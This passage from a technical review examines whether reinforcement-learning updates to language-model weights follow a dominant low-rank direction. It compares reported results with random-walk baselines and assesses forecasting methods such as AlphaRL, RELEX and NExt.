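In a random path, the first component holds 81% of the energy, the second 9% and the third 3%. The first holds 84.5% of the energy in the top five components. Its coefficient rises as a quarter of a sine wave, sin(πt/2T) for a run of T steps, and a straight line fits this curve with an R² of 0.96. The coefficients of the later components follow faster sine waves, which rise and fall during the run.

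Wei and colleagues reported the same result for RLVR. They also measured how well a pattern found early in a run matches the later weights. They used the first 75 steps of a 500-step run to compute the leading pattern and fit a line to its coefficient. They then extended the line to later steps and compared the predicted updates with the real ones.

The table compares their results with a random walk and with a walk that has a small, steady drift. By step 500, the drift has moved the weights two-thirds as far as the random steps have, which is enough to give an R² of 0.98.

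| Measure | Random walk | With small drift | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of line through leading coefficient | 0.96 | 0.98 | Above 0.98 for most matrices |
| Leading share within top five | 84.5% | 88% | 81.4% (one matrix) |
| Cosine of whole-run pattern with update at step 100 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Cosine of predicted and real update, step 100 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Cosine of predicted and real update, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
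| Predicted length over real length, step 100 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| Predicted length over real length, step 500 | 2.47 | 2.13 | 2.70 |

Only the R² suggests a drift. On every other measure, the RLVR run either matches the random walk or differs from it in the opposite direction from the drifting walk. The path's concentration in one component is therefore not evidence that RLVR moves the weights in a special direction.

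The cosine of 0.35 at step 500 matches the value expected for a random walk, which is (2√2/π)√(75/t) at step t. In a random walk, all of this similarity comes from the 75 steps that the prediction and the real update share. A simple reading of the falling cosine is that the early pattern matches almost none of the later movement in weight space. This is simpler than the reading of Wei and colleagues, who describe the fall as a growing departure of the prediction from the true path.

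But chance cannot explain why models that kept only the leading pattern retained nearly all of their gains in math accuracy. The leading pattern is a weighted average of the updates at all the checkpoints, so it partly averages out random movement and keeps any consistent drift. A drift too small to stand out in these measures could still account for most of the gains.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the random-walk baseline for a closely related method, principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the path's average position before finding its main directions, whereas Wei and colleagues measure from the starting weights. With PCA's centering, component k of a long random walk accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Simulated walks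 of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

In the centered case, the first coefficient follows half a cosine wave, which a line fits even better, with an R² of 0.986. In a study that centers its data, an R² above 0.98 would therefore not be evidence that the path differs from a random walk. Plotting one component against another gives a smooth, regular curve (a Lissajous curve), even though the walk itself is irregular. This is another reason to discount the smooth plots of leading vectors by Cai and colleagues, who applied PCA before t-SNE.

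Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the baseline holds under a wide range of conditions. The noise can be stronger in some directions than in others, as long as it covers many more dimensions than there are steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, does not change each component's share of the variance in a very long walk, though it shifts variance toward the first components in a shorter one. A force pulling the weights back toward a minimum does change the result. The path at first resembles a free random walk, but it later wanders at a roughly fixed distance from the minimum, and its variance spreads over more components.

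They also compared the baseline with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, over 150,000 steps. The variances matched a random walk except in the first component, which was far larger than chance would produce, particularly near the end of training. They concluded that the network behaved like a random walk with a large drift. The method can therefore detect a strong drift, which makes the absence of one from most of the RLVR measures more informative.

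### Why partial least squares fits almost anything

The average R² of 0.914 that Cai and colleagues found between the leading left singular vector and accuracy needs a baseline of its own. With a single component, partial least squares builds its weights by adding up the standardized vectors, each multiplied by the accuracy at its checkpoint:

w ∝ Σ y_t ũ_t,

where y_t is the accuracy minus its average. Suppose that the vectors are pure noise and have nothing to do with one another. They are then nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of w with the vector from checkpoint s picks out the single term y_s and almost nothing else. The method has in effect stored the accuracy of each checkpoint and read it back. For n checkpoints and vectors with p entries, the resulting R² is about

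1 / (1 + n/p).

With 20 checkpoints and 4,000 entries, this is 0.995. Even with 200 checkpoints it is 0.95, which is higher than the reported average.

The real vectors are related because neighboring checkpoints share most of their training steps. This leaves the method less freedom, and may be why the reported value is lower than the value for noise. But the overlap also creates a problem, because a vector that changes gradually will correlate with accuracy that rises gradually, even if the two are unrelated. Nelson and Kang found such spurious correlation between independent random walks even after removing a linear trend from each.

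The R² of 0.914 is therefore not evidence that the leading direction tracks what the model has learned. Repeating the fit with the accuracy curve of an unrelated run would be a simple check. If the R² stayed near 0.9, the original value would reflect only the method's flexibility and the smoothness of both quantities.

### Persistent singular vectors are harder to fake

In a random walk, the leading singular vectors of the update change direction much more than the full update does. For square matrices with n rows, the leading left singular vectors at steps 20 and 80 typically have a cosine of only about 2.5/√n. At n = 2,000 this is roughly 0.05, while the full updates have a cosine of 0.5. Unrelated vectors of that dimension would average about 0.02.

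The difference arises because the singular values of noise are close together. In a random 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, the largest two typically differ by only about 0.4%, so the next 60 steps easily reorder and mix the directions.

A leading vector that stays nearly fixed from step 20 to step 80 therefore rules out unstructured noise, but a high share in the trajectory SVD does not. This matters for the method of Deng and colleagues, which estimates the leading output directions during a short, clean warm-up and projects later gradients onto them. If the updates were unstructured noise, those directions would be almost useless a few dozen steps later.

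Structured noise is a more serious alternative. Suppose each step adds the matrix gvᵀ, where the input pattern v is fixed and the output column g is random. This could happen if the inputs to a layer shared a strong pattern. The right singular vector would then never change direction, even though the training had no goal. The left vector would follow a random walk, with a cosine of √(20/80) = 0.5 between the two checkpoints. If the noise also favored a single output pattern, both vectors would stay fixed.

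The chance value for output-side similarity between steps 20 and 80 can therefore be 0.05, 0.5 or even close to 1, depending on the structure of the noise. Altaf's controls suggest this concern is realistic, since text with its words scrambled gave more concentrated updates than ordinary text. A persistent direction is good evidence of structure in training, but showing that the structure comes from learning the task requires a further test.

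### Controls that could separate drift from noise

The most useful control uses only the checkpoints a study already has. It reverses the sign of a random half of the changes between neighboring checkpoints, then adds up all the changes to make a new path. Each change keeps its size and axis, so the new path still has more noise along any axis where the noise was larger, but a steady drift largely cancels out. If the leading direction persists just as well along the new path, its persistence does not depend on drift.

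Shuffling the order of the changes tests whether the path's straightness depends on that order. The endpoint and any constant drift stay the same. Suppose a run moves 50 steps along one axis and then 50 along another. The original path bends sharply, while the shuffled path runs roughly along the diagonal. A path that becomes straighter after shuffling must have turned during training.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) applies similar controls to the path of a single input vector, which an optimizer adjusts in stages so that a frozen language model can reproduce more and more text from it. The study compares this path with random walks that have the same jump sizes in shuffled order, and also shuffles the jumps themselves. The paths occupied few dimensions, but vectors optimized independently for the same text ended up far apart and nearly perpendicular. The low dimension therefore came from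 starting each stage where the last one ended, and did not mean that only a small set of solutions existed. Repeated RLVR runs from the same model could similarly test whether their leading patterns agree.

Held-out checkpoints are also useful if the test excludes the steps already used. A study can compare a prediction from the first 75 steps with W_500 − W_75 instead of ΔW_500, which lowers the chance value of the cosine from 0.35 to zero. For partial least squares, the equivalent test is to predict accuracy at later checkpoints not used in the fit.

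Simulated random walks can serve as baselines for everything else if they have the same step sizes, number of checkpoints and storage precision as the real run. The strictest comparison is a training run with the same model, prompts and optimizer but with rewards assigned at random. Its gradients pass through the same layers and have much of the same structure, but the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

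## Can the early part of a run predict the rest?

Reinforcement learning of a language model can take days of computing time. Several research groups have tried to shorten it by training for a while, predicting the later weights, and skipping the steps in between. Forecasting is also a stricter test of whether the weights move in a consistent direction than fitting a line to a finished run, because the first steps of a random walk contain no information about the direction of the later ones.

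Every method below estimates a change early in the run and extends it. The methods differ in what they expect to stay fixed.

| Method | Input | Assumed to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaRL | Leading direction and accuracy at each early checkpoint | Each matrix's input direction, and a linear relation between its output vector and accuracy |
| RELEX | All early checkpoints | One pattern of change per matrix, growing at a constant rate |
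| Weight extrapolation | Weights at two checkpoints | Direction and speed of every weight |
| Logit extrapolation | Outputs of two checkpoints | Rate of change of every token's score |
| Periodic re-grounding | The latest block of real steps | Direction and speed, but only until the next block |
| NExt | 15 early checkpoints | A learned rule that links past changes to future ones |

### Working backward from accuracy

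AlphaRL, the method of Cai and colleagues, takes the leading left singular vector u₁ of a matrix's update at each early checkpoint and multiplies it by the size of the whole update, giving ‖ΔW_t‖u₁. It then uses partial least squares to relate this vector to the model's accuracy, rather than to time. AlphaRL runs the fit in reverse to find the vector that would correspond to a target accuracy, and combines it with the latest right singular vector v₁ to form a rank-1 update.

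Suppose one entry of the vector is 2, 3 and 4 at checkpoints that reach 50%, 60% and 70% of the target accuracy. The entry rises by 1 for every 10 percentage points, so the forecast for 100% is 7.

Cai and colleagues took the accuracies from MATH-500, which is also one of their six evaluation sets. The method therefore uses some information from a test that should have been held out, although this is only one number per checkpoint, and scores on the other five sets also rose. The target accuracy is a more serious problem. They set it to 1 and describe the accuracies as relative, which elsewhere in the paper means relative to the fully trained model. If it means the same here, the fit needs the final score of the run it is meant to replace.

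The table gives average accuracy on the six sets for Qwen3-8B-Base, recalculated from the individual scores because a few of the printed averages are slightly off.

| Algorithm | After 10% | With AlphaRL | After 40% | With AlphaRL | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 40.5 | 46.5 | 46.2 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 39.4 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 39.1 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 51.2 |

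AlphaRL improved every model. Applied after 40% of training, it closed 99% of the remaining gap to the final score for DAPO, 59% for GRPO and 44% for RLOO. Cai and colleagues summarize the results as a speedup of up to 2.5 times with over 96% of the final performance. But the models had already reached 86% to 91% of their final scores before AlphaRL changed them.

The early forecasts show that the linear relation AlphaRL fitted between accuracy and the output vector early in training did not hold for the rest of the run. If it had, a forecast aimed at full accuracy would have reached it from any stage of training. Instead, AlphaRL closed only 30% to 46% of the gap after 10% of the run, and about 20% after 5% of the DAPO run.

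The method works beyond one model family. With DAPO on four other models, including GLM-4-9B and Llama3-8B, AlphaRL closed between 82% and 98% of the gap after 40% of training. In the poker experiment, it raised the win rate at that point from 43% to 59%, compared with 65% after full training. On the MATH-500 test, AlphaRL's forecast from 60% of the same poker run scored 81%, four points above the fully trained model, so the predicted update overshot its target.

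### Extending one shared pattern

Wei and colleagues call their method RELEX. It needs no accuracy scores and works on each weight matrix separately, in three steps:

1. Use the trajectory SVD to find the leading pattern P of the early checkpoints.
2. Fit a line c(t) = at + b to the pattern's coefficient at those checkpoints.
3. Extend the line to a later step T and set the weights to W_0 + (aT + b)P.

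Suppose a matrix has only two weights, and the updates at steps 25, 50 and 75 are (10, 1), (20, 1) and (30, −1). The leading pattern is exactly (1, 0), with coefficients 10, 20 and 30. The fitted line is c(t) = 0.4t, so RELEX predicts the update (200, 0) at step 500. A simpler method, drawing a line from the starting weights through the weights at step 75, would give (200, −6.7). Both methods give the same forecast for the first weight, but the simpler one also magnifies the small, erratic change in the second weight, which RELEX discards.

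Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, until their accuracy leveled off, which happened within 500 steps. RELEX used the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest. The table gives accuracy on MATH and average accuracy over MATH and five harder test sets. ExPO is an older method that adds a fixed multiple of the change so far.

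| Method | 1.5B, MATH | 1.5B, average | 4B, MATH | 4B, average | 8B, MATH | 8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2 | 19.1 | 64.0 | 26.2 | 73.9 | 30.8 |
| Full training | 71.5 | 28.4 | 85.5 | 42.3 | 88.5 | 47.1 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 30.0 | 85.6 | 43.0 | 87.4 | 46.2 |
| Weight extrapolation | 70.4 | 28.3 | 82.8 | 40.3 | 87.2 | 43.7 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 27.2 | 82.7 | 39.8 | 85.5 | 41.7 |
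| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 26.3 | 80.7 | 36.6 | 85.0 | 41.5 |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 | 25.0 | 79.2 | 36.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |

RELEX matched full training on the two smaller models with 15% of the compute, and came within 1.1 points of it on the largest model with 20%. It had the best MATH score of the five forecasting methods on every model.

Two features of the comparison make these results look somewhat stronger than they are. The table omits the last real checkpoint, so it does not show how much the forecast added to what training had already achieved. Wei and colleagues also tried observation windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps, and the headline result for each model uses the window with the highest MATH score at step 500. The choice of window changes the score by about one point for the 1.5B model and up to three for the 8B model. A user could choose a window the same way with little compute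 by testing several forecasts, but would need separate problems to get an unbiased score.

### Rank, curve and range

Wei and colleagues tested variants of RELEX on the 1.5B model, using the first 75 steps. The table shows MATH accuracy at three predicted steps.

| Version | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern, straight line | 70.0 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Five patterns | 68.4 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
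| Ten patterns | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.5 |
| Raw weights | 68.5 | 69.8 | 70.7 |
| One pattern, cubic curve | 17.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pattern, neural network | 69.5 | 70.5 | 72.1 |

Using more patterns did not help. Wei and colleagues explain this as denoising. In their account, the leading pattern keeps the steady part of the change, while the weaker ones mostly add fluctuations that extrapolation magnifies. The differences of about one point fit this account, but they come from one model and one window.

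The cubic curve failed because its errors grow quickly. Step 500 is 6.7 times as far from the start as step 75, where the window ends, so a cubic term grows by a factor of almost 300 between them. An error in that term equal to 1% of the observed change at step 75 becomes three times the whole observed change by step 500. The neural network did slightly better than the line at steps 300 and 500, so the reason to use a line is its simplicity more than its accuracy.

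The forecasts become unreliable at longer range. Each cell below gives the MATH accuracy predicted weights achieved at step 500, then at step 1,000.

| Model | First 50 steps | First 75 | First 100 | First 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.8, 66.3 | 71.6, 68.4 | 70.4, 71.2 | 70.9, 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 84.1, 78.3 | 85.6, 73.6 | 85.0, 61.3 | 83.7, 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 84.7, 22.7 | 87.0, 50.4 | 87.7, 82.4 | 87.5, 85.6 |

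With a 50-step window, the 8B model scored 22.7% at step 1,000, down from 73.9% before training. All three models were worse at step 1,000 than at step 500 with that window, although the abstract cites a forecast from 50 steps to 1,000 as an example of continued improvement.

Longer windows helped the 1.5B and 8B models but hurt the 4B model, whose score at step 1,000 fell from 78.3% to 50.9% as the window grew. If the direction were fixed, more observations should improve the estimate, so the 4B result is hard to reconcile with a fixed direction. However, a poor score alone could mean either that the direction was wrong or that the weights had moved too far along it. Wei and colleagues recommend choosing the window separately for each model.

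### Extending raw weights or outputs

Weight extrapolation, proposed by Wang and colleagues, uses only two checkpoints, at steps t₀ and t₁. The forecast for step t is

W_t ≈ W_{t₀} + β(W_{t₁} − W_{t₀}), where β = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

If a weight rises from 0.100 at step 0 to 0.103 at step 300, its forecast for step 900 is 0.109. The forecast multiplies the change over the first 300 steps by β = 3, so it also triples any random movement in those steps.

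On AIME 2024, accuracy rose at first as the target step moved further away, because the model moved further in a useful direction, then fell as the errors grew. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked near step 900. Wang and colleagues advise placing the first checkpoint 20% to 30% of the way through the available training steps and the second at the end. They also recommend tuning β on validation problems, since the best value depends on the task. Once β is tuned this way, the "future step" only describes how far the model is moved, and the method no longer predicts where the run would be at a given time.

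Logit extrapolation applies the same formula to the model's outputs. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely at the first checkpoint, and training raises A's probability to 60% by the second. A's odds have then risen from 1 to 1.5. Tripling the change in logits cubes this ratio, giving odds of about 3.4 and a probability of 77%. This method doesn't change the weights, so a user has to run both checkpoints to generate text.

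On the DeepScaleR checkpoints, logit extrapolation averaged 46.7% across three math sets and one coding set, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method continues the early improvement while avoiding damage late in training, such as overfitting or less varied answers. But in Wei and colleagues' comparison, it had the lowest MATH score of the five methods on every model, 6 to 7 points below full training. Wei and colleagues used only the first 15% to 20% of a run whose accuracy then leveled off, whereas Wang and colleagues compared their forecast with a run that may have deteriorated.

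### Alternating real and predicted steps

Errors grow with distance, so Wang and colleagues also tried shorter forecasts with frequent corrections, which they call periodic re-grounding. Each cycle has m steps of real training followed by n predicted steps. Every predicted step repeats the average of the real ones:

W_{k+1} = W_k + (W_{τ+m} − W_τ)/m,

where τ is the step at which the cycle began. If 20 real steps raise a weight by 0.0002, the next 100 predicted steps raise it by another 0.001. Real training then resumes from the new position and can correct the direction.

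With 100 real and 100 predicted steps per cycle, the model reached 40% on AIME 2024 after 900 real steps, a 1.6-fold speedup over ordinary training. With 20 real and 100 predicted steps per cycle, it passed 38% after 180 real steps, while ordinary training needed 1,100. The headline 6.1-fold speedup comes from this second comparison, so it applies to one test and one accuracy level.

Comparisons at a fixed number of real steps are less dramatic. The average score rose by 1.7 points at 200 steps, 2.1 at 400, 1.9 at 800 and 1.0 at 1,200. All three math scores improved at every step count, but the coding score fell at two of the four. The schedule also varied, with cycles of 300 real and 600 predicted steps in the 400-step comparison and 100 of each in the others.

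Raising the learning rate tenfold instead cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradients, which a higher rate amplifies. That can't be the whole explanation, because repeating the average of 20 noisy steps amplifies their noise too. If steps did not depend on the current weights, 20 real steps plus 100 predicted ones would end exactly where 20 steps at six times the rate would. Prediction presumably works better because the real steps are small, so the model generates its answers and computes its gradients along a stable path.

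*RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) uses extrapolation more cautiously. After each round of reinforcement learning, it extends the latest change, in either the weights or the outputs, to create a hypothetical future model. It then trains the current model to match the hypothetical model's probabilities for each token. The next round of reinforcement learning provides a new direction, so the method doesn't need any direction to last long. RISE outperformed ordinary RLVR on math, other sciences, coding and multi-step agent tasks, but took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long to run.

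These results extend the evidence beyond math, but they support a weaker claim than a long forecast would. Li and colleagues say that strict linearity is unnecessary, because three directions hold about 87% of the variance in their runs. (A long random walk would give 83% if the calculation first subtracts the average position, and 93% if it doesn't.) They also point out that extrapolation amplifies any update, good or bad, and they rely on the rewards to keep the direction useful.

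### A learned predictor

Chen and colleagues found that a line fitted to ten early checkpoints often failed to predict the next five, so they replaced the line with a small neural network. Their method, NExt, trains a model with LoRA for 150 steps and saves a checkpoint every 10. For each matrix, it computes the rank-1 component of the change since the start and of the change since the previous checkpoint. The network takes these components as input and learns to predict the rank-1 component of the change over the next 50 steps.

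At step 150, NExt uses the network to predict a future weight change, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds it to the weights. The model then trains for another 100 real steps. The table compares the result with ordinary GRPO on four Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models. The scores are averages over two math sets for the two smaller models and five for the two larger ones.

| Model | Start | GRPO, 250 steps | GRPO, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 | Weight extrapolation, 250 | NExt, 250 |
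|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.9 | 18.9 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| 3B | 23.5 | 29.5 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 7B | 19.1 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| 14B | 20.8 | 26.3 | 27.7 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 28.3 |

NExt scored slightly higher than 400 steps of full GRPO on all four models while using 37.5% fewer steps. For the 3B model, the running time fell from 18.7 to 11.7 hours. On MMLU-Pro, NExt's average scores were within a point of those after 400 steps of GRPO.

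In six of the eight comparisons, the two linear methods scored below ordinary GRPO with the same number of steps, so extrapolation gave no benefit in those cases. This is the clearest independent evidence against the speedups reported for them, though methods often do worse when competing groups test them, because those groups tune them less carefully.

The gains from NExt may not come from its nonlinearity. NExt also uses LoRA, unlike the linear methods, and replacing LoRA with full-parameter training lowered its final score by 1.8 points on the 1.5B model and 2.3 on the 3B model. Chen and colleagues did not test linear extrapolation within the same LoRA procedure, and in Wei and colleagues' experiment a neural network had no consistent advantage over a straight line. Part of the final score also comes from real training after the jump. The last 100 steps raised the 1.5B model's score by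 2.8 points from 18.8%, and the 3B model's by 1.9 points from 29.1%.

### What a successful forecast proves

A forecast can recover the accuracy of a trained model without recovering its weights. For RELEX on the 1.5B model at step 500, the earlier comparison with a random walk gave a length ratio of 2.70 and a cosine of 0.35. With the real update as the unit of length, the distance between the predicted weights and the real ones is about

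√(1 + 2.70² − 2 × 2.70 × 0.35) ≈ 2.5.

The starting weights are at a distance of 1, so RELEX predicted the weights much worse than if it had assumed that training changes nothing. Its accuracy on the problems still matched that of full training. Many different sets of weights evidently solve these problems equally well, so a high score can't show that RELEX correctly predicted the path training would have taken.

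Accuracy is also easy to match once it has started to level off. On the 1.5B model, RELEX's forecast for step 100, only 25 steps beyond its window, scored 67.8%, which captures 84% of the gain from 500 steps of training. Extending the forecast by another 400 steps added 3.8 points. A method can do well on such a curve if it moves the weights by roughly the right amount and does no harm.

Moving further in the early update direction may strengthen a skill the model already has. ExPO recovered 79% to 87% of the gain on MATH by amplifying the early change, without modeling how training proceeds. This agrees with the evidence that the base model solves many more problems when given a short opening from a trained model. Wang and colleagues similarly argue from their own results that current RLVR mainly amplifies ways of reasoning established early in training. If so, extrapolation works because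 the useful direction appears early, and it should fail for an ability that the model acquires only after the observation window. None of these studies tested such a case.

Moving further in the same direction does not always improve accuracy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) extended the line through two checkpoints of a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. Further along the line, fewer programs exceeded their resource limits but more gave wrong answers. The share of solved problems stayed nearly flat over a wide range, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this trade-off. Beyond that range, the model's output collapsed.

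Most of the long-range forecasts come from Qwen models trained on math, where a program can check the answers and the starting model often has much of the skill already. AlphaRL's results on GLM, Llama and poker are the main exceptions. Wei and colleagues list other model families, other algorithms and coding as open questions for RELEX.

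## Why would one direction dominate an update?

Forecasting methods such as RELEX work only if a useful direction stands out early in a run, but their success does not explain why one does. Cai and colleagues looked for a cause by comparing kinds of training. They found that SFT and distillation shifted the token embeddings broadly while reinforcement learning hardly moved them, but they did not identify a mechanism. Other work proposes several mechanisms, some of which would produce a leading direction even if the model learned nothing useful.

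### Adding up the tokens

At each token i in a batch, a linear layer y = Wx receives an input vector x_i, its activation. Backpropagation, which computes gradients from the network's output backward, supplies an error vector e_i for the same token. It holds the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the layer's output. Changing the weights by a small matrix D changes the output at token i by Dx_i, and so changes the loss by e_iᵀDx_i. Collecting the coefficient of each entry of D and adding over the tokens gives the gradient

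G = Σ e_i x_iᵀ.

Each term is an outer product, so it has rank 1. In RLVR, e_i also contains the advantage, which is the answer's reward relative to its group.

Ye and colleagues derive this formula and argue that it supports rank-1 dominance because it is an average of rank-1 matrices. But every matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices, even one with no dominant direction. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the sum of two rank-1 matrices, and its two directions are equally strong. The formula also holds for SFT, whose updates fail the rank-1 test, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning differs.

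One direction dominates only if the terms have something in common. For N tokens with mean error ē and mean activation x̄, the gradient splits exactly into

G = N ē x̄ᵀ + Σ (e_i − ē)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ.

The first part points in a single direction, and its size grows in proportion to N. Positive and negative products partly cancel in the second part, whose size grows only in proportion to √N if the deviations are unrelated. In the following example, the first entry of each vector is the same for all six tokens and the second entry varies.

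| Token | Activation | Error | Product of second entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | −1 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 6 | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 |

Both means are (1, 0), so the shared part has rows (6, 0) and (0, 0). The token-specific part has rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), because two of the six products cancel two others. The leading direction holds 36/40, or 90%, of the energy, even though the shared and token-specific parts of each vector are equally large.

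Real activations have a strong mean. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same split to train models with 4-bit numbers. In a late layer of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they pretrained, the mean activation had a cosine of about 0.99 with the leading direction of the activations. The mean grew stronger during training. The errors had a much weaker mean, so the shared part of the gradient is smaller than one would expect from the activations alone.

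A strong mean activation can concentrate the gradient even if the errors are random. When the errors average zero and are unrelated to the activations, the expected share of the gradient's energy along the mean activation x̄ equals the mean's share of the activations' energy. If the mean accounts for half of the activations' energy, about half of the gradient's energy lies in one direction. That direction has a fixed input side and a random output side, as in the structured noise described earlier. A strong mean could also contribute to the concentrated updates that Altaf found after training on scrambled text.

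### When the gradient spreads out

Each row of G is a combination of activations, so the activations limit which input directions a gradient can contain. *AGZO* (2026) reports that in language model fine-tuning, a few directions dominate each layer's gradient, and the activations almost entirely determine the subspace those directions span.

The limit is strictest when a layer receives few distinct inputs, because a gradient computed from K distinct inputs has at most K directions. This fits the low-rank updates of the robot policies' Timestep Modules. Oh and colleagues found that the leading input directions of these updates responded most strongly at exactly the refinement steps used in training. But fixed steps don't always produce low-rank updates. In image and video generators trained by reinforcement learning, the corresponding updates needed 29% to 80% of the available rank to hold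 95% of the energy.

Concentrated activations do not guarantee a concentrated gradient either. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, proved that activations have a low stable rank in several kinds of randomly initialized networks, and measured low stable ranks in small language models throughout training. Yet the gradients spread over many directions after a short initial period. A least-squares layer illustrates why. Its gradient is proportional to (W − W*)AAᵀ, where the columns of A are the activations and W* is the best weight matrix. Gradient descent removes the error along the strongest activation direction first, so later gradients come mostly from the error that remains.

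The nuclear rank, (Σσ_i)²/Σσ_i², measures how spread out a matrix's singular values are, and weak directions influence it much more than they influence stable rank. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a nuclear rank of 60.5 but a stable rank of 2. A gradient can therefore have a high nuclear rank and still have one direction far stronger than the rest.

The errors can be diverse as well. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) examined the matrix of errors at the output layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, which is the gradient with respect to the logits. Fewer than 1,000 components reproduced 70% of this matrix, but reproducing 99.9% took up to 30,000 components for a batch of 500,000 tokens.

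*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that the first gradient step of a two-layer network with random initial weights is nearly rank-1, and shows that its direction contains information about the training labels. The network has a single output, so each example's error at the hidden layer, e_i, is roughly a number times the vector of output weights. That vector is the same for every example, so the terms e_i x_iᵀ add up to roughly one outer product.

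This result does not extend far into training. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves that the gradient is no longer rank 1 at the second step. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows that even the first step produces several rank-1 components if the learning rate grows with the number of examples. In addition, a language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary, so a single reward per answer does not force its errors to share a direction.

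### Unbalanced rewards and the output layer

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the most specific account of a dominant direction in reinforcement learning. The account concerns the output layer, which turns the final hidden state h into a logit for each token in the vocabulary.

In GRPO, the advantages within a group add up to zero. In the earlier example, three right answers at 0.625 balance five wrong ones at −0.375, before any division by the spread. AsymGRPO divides the negative advantages by a constant δ. With δ = 0.5, each wrong answer gets −0.75 and the net advantage is −1.875. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, also gives a negative net advantage if the rewards are 1 and −1 and the model solves fewer than half of the problems.

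Consider the row of output weights that belongs to token j. When training raises the probability of sampled tokens in proportion to their advantages A_i, the gradient for this row is

g_j = Σ A_i (1[y_i = j] − π_ij) h_i,

where y_i is the token sampled at position i, 1[y_i = j] is 1 if that token is j and 0 otherwise, and π_ij is the probability of token j at that position. The vocabulary of the main model has 152,064 tokens, and many never appear in a given batch. For these, the first term is zero. The proposition assumes that π_ij h_i equals a fixed product π_j h̄ at every position, where h̄ is the mean hidden state. The gradient then becomes

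g_j = −A_net π_j h̄,

where A_net is the sum of the advantages over all sampled tokens. Plain gradient descent would barely move this row, because π_j is tiny. SignSGD, an optimizer that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, moves it by

−η sign(A_net) sign(h̄),

where η is the learning rate. This step is the same for every unsampled token, however unlikely the token is, so together their rows form an exactly rank-1 update. A negative net advantage makes all these tokens more likely, and a positive one makes them less likely. If the advantages balance, this common movement disappears.

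Suppose h̄ is (0.5, −0.2), A_net is −2, and two unsampled tokens have probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. Plain gradient descent moves the first token's row by η(0.0001, −0.00004) and the second's by a ten-thousandth of that. SignSGD moves both rows by η(1, −1).

Adam behaves like signSGD if it has no memory of earlier gradients. Decugis and colleagues saw the same effect for rarely sampled tokens when they simulated Adam with a realistic memory, but they did not prove it. The assumption about hidden states also leaves out any link between the probabilities of unsampled tokens and whether an answer is right.

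### How strong the lock-in is

Decugis and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring the leading direction's share of the energy in the output layer's update since SFT. The table gives the values after long training. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by spread, and Power gives more weight to hard problems. The last column shows the output layer's share of the whole model's update, measured by norm.

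| Model | Method | Balanced? | Leading share | σ₁/σ₂ | In output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AsymGRPO, δ = 0.3 | No | About 78% | 7.1 | About 97% |
| 7B, longer context | AsymGRPO, δ = 0.5 | No | 96% | 7.0 | 88.5% |
| 7B | REINFORCE | No | About 81% | 8.5 | Not reported |
| 7B | Dr. GRPO | Yes | 62% | 4.0 | Under 10% |
| 7B | Power | Yes | 61% | 3.6 | Under 10% |
| 14B | Dr. GRPO | Yes | 11% | 4.5 | 3.2% |
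| 32B | AsymGRPO, δ = 0.8 | No | 45.6% | 8.9 | 4.0% |
| 32B | Dr. GRPO | Yes | 2.2% | 2.2 | 0.7% |

For random matrices of these shapes, the leading share would be only 0.02% to 0.04%, so even the last run's 2.2% is far above noise. Updates are more concentrated in the unbalanced runs at both model sizes that allow a comparison. The effect on the whole model is much smaller at 32 billion parameters, where the output layer accounts for only 4% of the update even in the unbalanced run, although δ was also milder there.

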